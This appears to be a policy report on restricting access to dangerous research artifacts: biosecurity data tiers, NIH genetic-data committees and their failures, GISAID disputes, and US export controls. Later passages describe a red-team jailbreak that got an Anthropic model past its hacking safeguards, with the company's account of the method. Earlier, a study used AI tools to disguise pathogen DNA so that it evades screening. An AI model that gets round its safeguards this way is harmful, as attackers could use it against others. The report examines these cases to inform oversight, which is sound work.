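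Committees would have a guaranteed deadline for deciding how to classify data and who may use it, and researchers could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues included these protections partly because NIH committees that control human genetic data can take months to decide, and their decisions are hard to challenge. They do not say how long the deadline should be, or whether an applicant would get access if the committee missed it.

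They want the board to be separate from the NIH, which funds much of the research it oversees and so may be too close to the scientists. The rules would also cover privately funded work, unlike many existing US policies. Because the secured computer systems would be expensive, Congress would pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use for a fee.

These controls would do little good if another country published the same kind of data without restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that all countries with major biology laboratories would eventually need similar rules. They expect governments to cooperate because no country benefits from the spread of these abilities. That may be too hopeful, since allied governments and international experts took months in 2012 to settle what to do about the same two papers.

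### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

NTI has proposed controls on the AI tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) draws on interviews with developers, funders and other experts, and divides the tools into four risk levels. Who may use a tool would depend on its risk level and on whether they get a full copy or run it on someone else's computers.

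| Risk level | Example | Who may have a full copy | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a common gene therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
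| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Above the lowest level, people who use a hosted tool face the same checks as people who want a full copy of a tool one level down. This makes sense because the host can watch for unusual requests and cut someone off, whereas a person with a full copy can remove any safeguards and pass the model on. Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a hosted version, but people who want the weights have to show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

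Hosting can also help people who would get little from an open release. A small laboratory may not have the computers to run a large model, or anyone who knows how to set it up. Carter and Butchello argue that a well-designed hosted service can reach more users than a download. They also say developers should accept peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as legitimate reasons for wanting the full model.

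One proposal suggests several ways for users to prove that they are legitimate. At the first stage, the gatekeeper checks an email address or phone number and looks for a connection to a relevant institution or group. An institutional email address would be enough to show this connection, and membership of a relevant group or a "reasonable explanation of affiliation" might be too. If the gatekeeper doesn't know the group, it can check whether the group has a website.

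The gatekeeper checks users more closely if they need to show a reason for access. It might call them or inspect a government identity document. It would also look for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, an ORCID iD or conference talks. If none of this is convincing, it can again accept a reasonable explanation. Users may also have to complete training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.

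For a full copy of the riskiest tools, the gatekeeper also verifies the project. It can ask for grant documents or evidence that an institution supports or oversees the work, or contact somebody else at the institution who knows the plans. An independent researcher may have none of these, but under this framework they could still qualify for hosted access by explaining why they need the tool.

The option to explain is the most useful part of the list for people without credentials, but an explanation is as easy to fake as a research plan. A gatekeeper who talks to the applicant can ask follow-up questions, which are harder to prepare for, but this takes time and depends on the gatekeeper's judgement. One of the experts interviewed wanted a person to make these decisions because automated checks would miss legitimate users in unusual circumstances.

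Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy often favor people at established, well-resourced institutions over people at newer, poorer or less traditional ones, especially in the Global South. They base this on interviews and experience with similar checks, and do not measure how many good applicants each check rejects. This bias can arise because grants, publications and a familiar university name tend to come together, so requiring several of them does little to help a capable scientist who has none.

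Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves. One interviewee said researchers might fear losing funding or facing intimidation if others learned what they were studying. International users might not trust a platform run by the US government. Scientists deterred for these reasons would never apply, so they would not appear in any count of rejected applicants.

Running the checks is another problem, particularly for academics. Carter and Butchello warn that institutions with few resources or high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system, as happened with several of the malware collections. They want funders to pay for shared platforms that would handle applications for many tools. Yassif says NTI will work with partners on a demonstration platform.

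### Microsoft's DNA screening study

One recent release comes close to what the NSABB wanted in 2012. Companies that make custom DNA screen customers' orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. In a 2025 study in *Science*, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere tested whether AI tools could disguise such sequences well enough to get past the screening. They judged some of their data and tools too risky to post openly, because somebody could use them to evade the screening or look for weaknesses in it.

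Microsoft arranged tiered access to this material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), according to Carter and Butchello. *Science* readers could see the study, but anyone who wanted the riskier data had to apply for it. Thirteen years earlier, the same journal had considered publishing part of Fouchier's paper, but no organization was ready to hold the rest and decide who could have it.

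Carter and Butchello describe a similar case in more detail, without naming the organization. The organization had a tool for disguising sequences, data on which disguised sequences were likely to work, and a record of which ones the screening caught. It was considering verifying each applicant's identity, requiring some affiliation with the life sciences community, and asking for a reasonable explanation of why they wanted the material. Applicants would also sign an agreement whose terms depended on what they received. The organization expected to spend staff time on every applicant and perhaps pay lawyers to draft the agreements.

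The Microsoft release was probably easier to arrange than selective access to the bird flu papers. The people who most clearly need it build or test DNA screening, and they are a much smaller group than the world's flu surveillance laboratories. The release also did not threaten an international agreement on sharing virus samples. The same arrangement may work well for other specialized datasets but not for findings that hundreds of public health laboratories need at once.

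Carter and Butchello do not say how many people have asked for the data, how many got it or how long they waited. Those figures would help other researchers judge whether a specialist organization can vet applicants without causing long delays, and whether people without an institution ever get access.

### What happens in an outbreak

Public health laboratories need some pathogen data most urgently when a new disease is spreading. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, applies the BDL proposal to early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the WHO declared a pandemic in March.

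The framework might have restricted much of that work. Data on how mutations affect the virus's ability to enter cells or avoid antibodies is the kind it assigns to BDL-3 or BDL-4. Even the genome would seem to fall under BDL-1, since the virus infects people. A laboratory might have lost days or weeks getting approval while many others waited for its results.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this objection and say governments should lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. According to the blog post, this exception is welcome but probably wouldn't take effect quickly enough. To lift the restrictions in January 2020, an expert panel would have had to judge the outbreak significant before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and its members might not have been able to meet in time.

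Advance approval could reduce the delay. A vaccine company or public health laboratory that already had BDL-3 access could start work the day the data arrived, without waiting for the exception. But this would mostly help large, established organizations. The first cases may appear where the local laboratory has never applied for access, and its scientists may be the ones with the patients and samples.

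Governments could also agree to open restricted data automatically after a set event, such as confirmed spread of a new virus between people in more than one place. This would be quicker than convening a panel, although it would sometimes release data for an outbreak that soon ended. Officials could then restrict new data on the virus again, but they could not recall what people had already downloaded.

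## Genetic databases: the record of committees that decide who may download

Bloomfield and colleagues want committees to decide who may download pathogen data, as committees already do for human genetic data. The NIH has run the genetic data committees since 2007 and has published some of the results. Its main system is dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which holds DNA data alongside information about people's health, behaviour and test scores.

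The NIH restricts this data mainly to protect the people it came from. Researchers strip out names before submitting it, but somebody with the right skills might still work out who a participant is. Participants also limit how scientists may use their data. Some agree only to research on one disease, or only to non-profit research.

### How a request works

According to the NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, an applicant must be a permanent employee of an institution, at the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows cannot apply, but they can use the data under such a person's supervision. The applicant describes the planned research and names an IT director, who vouches for the institution's computer security. The request then goes to a signing official, an administrator who can legally bind the institution. Applicants cannot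 fill either role, and both officials must have an email address from their organization.

If the signing official approves, an NIH data access committee reviews the request. It checks whether the research fits the limits on how the data may be used and whether it could harm a group of people, for instance by stigmatizing them. The committee can approve the request, reject it or return it for changes. Approval lasts a year, after which the researcher must report on the work and either apply for renewal or close the project.

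This affiliation requirement is a much stronger check than TrustAIRLab's form, because an institution has to sign every request. It also excludes all independent researchers. A self-employed geneticist with a long publication record has no signing official, and the NIH's instructions list no other way to apply.

### Requests and waiting times

The best recent figures come from *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data in fiscal year 2023 and approved around 78% of them.

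The other 22% were probably not all final refusals, since a rejected applicant gets a reason and can submit a corrected request. Common reasons for rejection include an inadequate letter from an ethics board, a research plan that doesn't fit the limits on the data, and an applicant being named as their own signing official. These checks catch honest applicants who fill in the form wrongly or ask for the wrong dataset, but a dishonest applicant can read the limits first and write a plan to match. The NIH's instructions describe no appeal to anyone outside the committee, so an applicant who thinks the committee misjudged the research can only reapply.

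*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned et al., 2019) reports that getting access to controlled cancer data in general takes an average of two to three months for a straightforward application, and up to six for a complicated one. One request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry. In an older survey, *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014), three-quarters of 80 dbGaP users said they had received their first data within four months.

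Committees account for only part of the wait, because a university's lawyers may also have to review the contract. One person wrote in a public comment to the NIH that several committees decided within one to three business days, while the National Cancer Institute's took two months. The commenter suggested giving applicants temporary access when a committee falls that far behind. Temporary access might be reasonable for a cancer dataset, but not for a more dangerous artifact.

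Committee members often do this work on top of their main jobs. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of committee members around the world, found that 71% did not have the work in their job descriptions. Every member had to take part in processing a request on 37% of committees, and 41% required a unanimous decision. On such committees, one member's absence could easily delay an urgent request.

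### What the violation counts leave out

By July 2018 the NIH had approved 42,292 requests and recorded 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. About half the violations were mistakes by the NIH or by the scientists who had supplied the data. In one case, described in the NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018), a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data.

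In seven cases, approved users did research outside their approved plans, and the NIH suspended them for three or six months. Another user put restricted data on a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. That user reported the mistake within 24 hours of noticing it and got a six-month suspension. The NIH says it confirmed that the three people destroyed their copies, but it doesn't say how it confirmed this.

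GAO lists another 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024, bringing the total across the two lists to 78. Excluding five cases of results published or presented too early and ten papers that failed to cite the database leaves 63. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a New York Times investigation, gives the same total. The NIH told McIntire that it had approved more than 92,000 requests since 2007.

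That would be a very low rate of violations, but neither number is reliable. If the NIH approved 78% of 47,200 requests in 2023, it approved almost 37,000 in that year alone, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 92,000. The agency may count requests in two different ways. The violation count includes only the cases the NIH learned about, which GAO found came from researchers' yearly reports, people who reported themselves and whistleblowers. The NIH did not routinely audit whether users encrypted the data or locked up the servers holding it.

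The NIH imposed penalties in only eight of the 40 later cases, and often imposed none on researchers who reported a mistake and quickly fixed it. That leniency makes sense because the agency relies on researchers to report their own mistakes, and fear of punishment could discourage them from doing so.

### Bryan Pesta and the Philadelphia data

Bryan Pesta, the applicant in the best-documented violation, met every formal requirement. He was a tenured professor at Cleveland State University in Ohio who wanted to study race and intelligence. In March 2018 John Fuerst, a graduate student working with him, wrote in an email that a project on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get the data. According to McIntire, the group believed the NIH would refuse their real topic. In April Pesta requested data on about 9,500 young people from the Philadelphia area, saying he would compare cognitive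 ability between the sexes, and the NIH approved the request.

Pesta was more open with his employer. That September he asked Cleveland State for paid leave to study whether ancestry predicts cognitive ability, and it agreed. In *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ. et al* (2025), Judge Helene White contrasts this clear description with his three requests to the NIH. The university therefore had evidence of his actual plans, but apparently nobody compared it with his NIH requests. A signing official can be a useful check only if they know what the applicant is working on.

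In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst and two others published a paper proposing that genes partly explain differences in test scores between Black and white Americans. Mainstream geneticists have rejected the group's work as biased and unscientific. Researchers at other universities complained about the paper, and in September the NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the data.

The investigation took until May 2021. The NIH found that Pesta had done research outside one of his approved plans, failed to report the paper when he renewed his access, and, without permission, uploaded data to a server in the Netherlands that predicts skin, hair and eye colour from DNA. The agency barred him from its controlled data for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever given a lead researcher, and rejected his appeal. Cleveland State fired him in 2022. He sued, arguing that the university had punished him for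 his views, but an appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2025. Pesta has called the upload an oversight and denies misleading the NIH.

The NIH couldn't be sure of getting all the data back. Pesta said he had destroyed his copy, but he and Fuerst had analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home, and he could not say whether Fuerst had made another. The NIH found that Fuerst apparently still had data and had refused to destroy it.

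Pesta's affiliation gave the authorities real power over him, and he lost a tenured job. It gave them almost none over Fuerst, whom Cleveland State could not fire. An affiliation requirement can fail this way whenever one eligible person applies on behalf of people who are ineligible. The NIH had assessed the professor who applied, while the British authorities assessed the people who wanted the data. The Guardian reported in 2024 that they had blocked another member of the group, Emil Kirkegaard, and his European colleagues from the country's genetic data because they were not "bona fide researchers".

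### The ABCD data

The same group got data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed more than 11,000 American children with brain scans, tests and DNA samples. McIntire reports that the NIH approved Pesta's request for the ABCD data about a year after ordering him to stop work on the Philadelphia data, while it was still investigating him. The NIH did not answer when asked why.

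The NIH could have avoided this mistake by refusing Pesta new data until it finished the investigation. A rule like that would sometimes delay an innocent researcher, so investigations would have to be much quicker than the 20 months this one took.

The study's leaders learned of the misuse when a researcher told them about social media posts, according to the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*. The NIH suspended Pesta around that time and told him to delete the data, but his collaborators have kept citing it. McIntire counts at least 16 papers based on the children's data. A 2024 book by Fuerst and his colleagues mentions the ABCD Study about 200 times.

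The letter stresses that nobody released the children's names, addresses or birthdays. In *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, the study's scientists object to McIntire's statement that they failed to keep the data safe. The NIH, not the study, does decide who gets access. But removing names doesn't stop someone from using the children's data to promote racial division, and several families told McIntire that they would never have taken part if they had known this could happen.

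In 2024 someone in China also obtained the ABCD data, which the NIH withholds from people in certain countries. According to McIntire, the person faked an affiliation with an American university. The NIH says it has made changes that will prevent this from happening again, but has not explained how the applicant got the data.

ABCD data is now held in a new NIH system. Users must train in responsible use, pass a test, belong to an accredited institution and have no record of misuse. They must also keep the data on computers that meet a demanding federal security standard, which the NIH extended to dbGaP in January 2025. According to *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*, from the University of California, San Diego, the university's signing office cannot approve a request until the applicant's computers comply. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing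 research*, reports that the rules are delaying projects and that researchers are looking for ways around them.

These rules will help against thieves, but they would have done less to stop Pesta, who told his university that he would use its laptop and then used his own computer. The NIH's All of Us programme, which aims to collect data from at least a million Americans, handles this problem better by letting researchers work with the data on its own platform and forbidding downloads. The programme carries out random audits, and the platform, which is cloud-based, alerts staff if someone connects from abroad without permission or moves a large amount of data. An approved user could still do research outside the plan, but would find it much harder to give someone else a copy of the data.

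### The bar on named countries

The NIH used to treat foreign applicants much like American ones. In the 2023 fiscal year about 7% of requests came from what the US government calls countries of concern, nearly all of them from China, and committees approved these at about the same rate as the rest. In April 2024 the NIH told its committees to reject new requests from those countries. Since 4 April 2025, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025), the NIH has barred all institutions located in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela from accessing its controlled data.

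American intelligence agencies had warned that foreign governments could use genetic data for surveillance or coercion. The NIH also told GAO that a few requests had raised doubts about who was making them, and that it could not carefully review more than 2,500 requests a year from these countries. But none of the 40 violations GAO listed involved a country of concern. The NIH may have missed some, since a spy agency would be unlikely to report its own violations. Still, at 2023 rates, the ban would turn away about 2,600 requests a year that the committees would have approved.

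The ban depends on an institution's location, unlike the export rules in the next section, which depend on a person's nationality. It is therefore only as effective as the NIH's check on affiliation. The person who faked a university post in 2024 would have got past a ban on Chinese institutions too.

### How far this applies to attack data

For genetic data, a low rate of violations may be good enough. Most of the 63 incidents exposed little, and in many the recipients said they had deleted the files. The same rate could be too high for a more dangerous artifact, such as a set of correct instructions for making a toxin, because a single incident might be disastrous. Suppose the artifact's owner approves 1,000 requests, each with an independent 63 in 92,000 chance of an incident, the rate the NIH's figures suggest. The probability of at least one incident is then 1 − (1 − 63/92,000)¹⁰⁰⁰,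 or about 50%.

The NIH can also catch misuse more easily than the owner of attack data could. Pesta's group published its results, so other scientists could read them and complain. Someone who wanted jailbreaks to commit a crime would not publish the results. Yearly reports would be no more useful, since an attacker could invent unremarkable findings or not renew access.

Two of the NIH's failures, an eligible person applying on behalf of someone ineligible and a stranger faking an affiliation, would be just as likely with attack data. But no patch can make leaked DNA data harmless, because a child will have the same DNA for life. The NIH therefore has less room to relax its rules on old genomes than an owner of attack data has with old jailbreaks.

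### GISAID and the scientists it cut off

GISAID is a database of virus sequences that launched in 2008 for influenza and now holds more than 17 million sequences from the virus that causes COVID-19. It restricts access to protect the laboratories that produce the data. New users register under their own names with an institutional email address and promise not to pass sequences on. These rules let laboratories share data early with less fear that others will use it without crediting them. Many countries submit mainly to GISAID, so the protection evidently matters to them.

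An ordinary GISAID account is enough to look up sequences. During the pandemic, GISAID also gave some scientists bulk sequence feeds for public websites that tracked new variants. These scientists came to depend on one supplier. In Science's *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*, a dozen of them complained of an opaque approval process, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. Many would not give their names because they feared losing access.

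In March 2023, Florence Débarre and other scientists used Chinese sequences from GISAID in a report on the origin of COVID-19. GISAID (2023) suspended their accounts while it investigated complaints that they had broken its terms. Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025) says GISAID restored access about a day later and called this a "show of goodwill". The following month, Science reported that GISAID had cut off other researchers, possibly in retaliation for criticism. The South China Morning Post reported that GISAID denied retaliating and said it was improving its governance.

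In the latest dispute, GISAID stopped supplying a data feed on 1 October 2025 to Nextstrain, a project that draws family trees of viruses to show how they are evolving. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, write that GISAID gave two reasons: its resources were limited, and few people were downloading a package of regional data that it prepared with Nextstrain. They replied that the package was a by-product and that the feed existed to update Nextstrain's website. Nextstrain (2025) counted more than 36,000 visitors to the affected page between March and September.

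In correspondence published by GISAID (2026), GISAID later told Nextstrain that it had authorized the feed only for the regional package, and that any other use broke its terms. That is hard to believe because, according to Bedford and Neher, the feed began in January 2020 and the package in May. They also say GISAID had asked them to display its logo on the website, which would be an odd request if it had never approved that use.

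In January 2026 GISAID defended this and three other terminations in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026*. It accused an evolutionary biologist of sharing the password to a feed, and said that one dashboard had gone without updates for long periods and another had let people download the underlying data anonymously. If the claims about the password and the anonymous downloads are true, GISAID had good reason to act, because either would let people get the data without accepting its terms. The neglected dashboard is a much weaker reason, because the 46-day gap between downloads that GISAID cited harms no laboratory.

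GISAID points out that all four lost only their feeds and kept their ordinary accounts. It also says it offered to produce Nextstrain's trees itself, and that Nextstrain accepted but never followed up. Bedford and Neher had objected that they change their software constantly and wanted to keep their analysis separate from GISAID's. By February 2026 they had given up on the feed, according to *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026). Members of the other affected projects joined them in a reply to GISAID.

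One developer appealed to GISAID's own Compliance Board, which upheld the decision. GISAID wrote the rules, investigated the breach and heard the appeal. Even a gatekeeper that never retaliates can silence people who depend on it, as the anonymous scientists in Science's report suggest. A neutral appeal body, like the one proposed for pathogen data, would give these people some protection.

Nextstrain still publishes trees based on GenBank, an open database, but these cover fewer countries, so the world has a poorer view of how the virus is changing. Nobody accused Nextstrain of putting anyone in danger. Some scientists have started their own database, Pathoplexus, which Think Global Health describes as growing slowly and in need of money.

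## Export-controlled research: vetting by nationality

The NIH turns away applicants whose institutions are in certain countries, while US export rules depend on the person's nationality. A company in Ohio may need a government licence to show a design to an engineer in the same office who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, but not to an American one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these rules to two AI models. Their developer, Anthropic, shut both down worldwide because it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

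### Technology, exports and foreign persons

The Export Administration Regulations mainly cover civilian products that also have military uses. They also cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use such a product. Both a blueprint and an engineer's spoken explanation can count as technology.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations. Its *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is called a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), a release happens when people exchange the technology in speech or writing, or when a foreign person inspects an item in a way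 that reveals the technology, so walking past a closed machine does not count.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of "foreign person" excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and certain protected individuals, such as refugees and people granted asylum. If someone has ties to two foreign countries, the one where they most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency is usually the one that counts, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports*. The table applies these rules to people working in the United States.

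| Person | Foreign person? | Country that counts |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | No | None |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No | None |
| Iranian citizen granted asylum | No | None |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | China |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa, born in Iran | Yes | Canada |

If a foreigner's status is uncertain, for instance because of possible links to a missile programme, the bureau looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

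A foreign person needs a licence only for certain combinations of technology and country, so a laboratory may be free to show a design to one foreign student but not another. The organization that holds the technology applies for the licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications. If the bureau intends to refuse, it explains why in a letter and allows 45 days for a reply. That is fairer than how OpenAI handled its identity check, telling some researchers they were ineligible without explaining why. But a foreign researcher still needs an employer or collaborator willing to do the paperwork.

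### The exclusion for open research

Published information is mostly outside the regulations. So are the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. The researchers must intend to publish, and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describes a large segment of academic research as fundamental.

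Suppose a university laboratory is designing a heat-sensing camera that needs a licence for China, and one of its doctoral students is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. The company funding the work has a contract that gives it 30 days to review each paper before publication, so it can decide whether to apply for patents and check for its confidential data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* allows both kinds of review, as long as the patent review causes only a temporary delay. The team is otherwise free to publish, so the student can work on the results without a licence.

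If one clause were changed to let the company refuse permission to publish, the results would lose the exclusion because the team had accepted a restriction. Showing them to the student would then be a deemed export to China. If the company later gave up its veto, the results would regain the exclusion. According to Berkeley Lab, accepting limits on team members' citizenship also ends the exclusion.

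Even under the first contract, the student may not be allowed to see everything. The exclusion covers what the research produces, and the University of Hawaii warns its staff that information a sponsor supplies may remain restricted. If the company sent drawings of an existing controlled camera, the university would have to keep them from the student or get a licence.

These rules can encourage researchers to publish a hazardous artifact rather than share it selectively. A dangerous method that a team publishes can fall outside the regulations. If the team instead sends it privately to ten careful colleagues, the regulations can apply, and a foreign colleague may need a licence to receive it. Many AI artifacts would probably need no licence for most countries, but a researcher who is unsure and has no lawyer to ask is legally safer posting the file publicly.

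Governments differ in what research they restrict. The Dutch government required an export licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu manuscript. American policy on federally funded fundamental research is to classify information that needs protection and leave the rest unrestricted, according to a passage reproduced in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to contracts between universities and companies. Under this policy, officials must decide that information is secret before they restrict it, which is harder than discouraging scientists from sharing it.

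### J. Reece Roth

J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking the military version of these rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company, had an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to control airflow over a drone's wings. Roth worked on the project and gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to its technical data. In 2006 he also took project documents on a trip to China, although a university official had warned him that the work was export-controlled.

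A jury convicted Roth in September 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Roth argued on appeal that the data was not controlled and that he had not wilfully broken the law. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the appeals court upheld the conviction. It ruled that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of military items.

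Like Bryan Pesta with the NIH's genetic data, Roth was allowed to have restricted material and passed it to people who were not. As an American, he needed no licence to receive the data, and the government relied on him to keep it from others. The case shows that the law can punish a careless or defiant professor. It is poor evidence that the students were dangerous, because prosecutors did not have to show that either had given anything to a foreign government.

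### Whether the rules work

Nobody has a good measure of how much technology these rules keep from foreign governments. Licence counts leave out employers that never realized they needed a licence. Since 2011, companies that want to hire a foreigner on the main visa for skilled workers have had to certify on the visa petition whether they need an export licence for that person. This makes employers consider the question, but they still assess for themselves whether they need a licence.

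Official reviewers have long doubted these controls. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general published *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology to Foreign Nationals in the U.S.* The inspector general considered it a weakness that an Iranian who became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian, and recommended that the bureau also consider a person's country of birth. The bureau asked for comments on the idea in 2005 and dropped it the following year, after universities and companies objected strongly.

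The bureau then appointed an advisory committee, which reported in December 2007 that the deemed-export rule no longer served its purpose. The committee wanted to replace it with tighter control of a much smaller set of technologies, but the government never replaced it. The committee also wanted officials to consider where a foreign researcher had lived and what they had done, as well as their most recent citizenship, which would have made the check fairer to some people but more intrusive for nearly everyone.

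There is somewhat better evidence that employers can turn away people the rules don't cover. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023, accusing it of discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying and refusing to hire them. Neither group needs an export licence, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in its account of the complaint. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. Still, employers have a reason to be too strict, since an export violation can lead to prison, while a rejected applicant may never learn why they were rejected.

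### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5 but had safeguards meant to block hacking requests. That day Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had found a jailbreak within hours. After two more days of testing, the jailbreak could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

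A report from Amazon seems to have caused more alarm in Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks, and that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the Treasury secretary and other officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had refused.

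On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a copy of the letter described in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by that night Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, though its older models stayed available.

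News reports disagreed about which Anthropic employees the order covered. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* both reported that it applied to the company's non-citizen employees. That description is too broad because Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which excludes green card holders in both the regulations and the statute reproduced by CustomsMobile. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reads the order the same way. An Anthropic engineer from France could therefore keep working on the model with a green card but not with a temporary work visa.

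This distinction also made the order hard to carry out. An email address doesn't show a user's nationality, and even a French passport doesn't show whether its holder is a US permanent resident. Anthropic would have had to check immigration documents for a very large number of customers. It said publicly that cutting off access for foreigners alone was not technically feasible at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

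Business customers had the same problem with their own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to find every internal tool that could send a request to the models. A foreign programmer might never open Claude but still use it through an automatic code checker. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

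### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It says the demonstration turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

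Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but some outsiders supported it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". HEAL Security reported that more than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter against the order. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* says the group's members helped draft the letter. Most signatories had presumably not seen the findings, and many needed the models for work.

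Anthropic's statement is less reassuring about the British jailbreak. The company wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. That may have been true, but Davies had already reported "substantial progress" toward one, so officials could reasonably worry about what his team, or a less friendly one, would find next.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's call. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's account.

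Whichever side was right about the severity, nationality had little to do with the flaw, since a jailbreak works as well for a criminal in Texas as for one in Moscow. The natural remedy was to repair the safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The order covered only foreigners, but it amounted to a recall because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality instantly, the order would have taken the model away from a large share of the world's defenders while leaving it available to every American attacker.

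### Trusted partners and withdrawal

Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

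In effect, Commerce had replaced the nationality check with an affiliation check. An Indian engineer could use Mythos 5 again only if they worked for a listed employer, such as a power company, whatever their skills. Commerce relied on the employer to know its staff, much as OpenAI relies on a bank's administrator under Daybreak. The change suggests that officials did not consider foreign nationality disqualifying in itself, even for the more dangerous of the two models.

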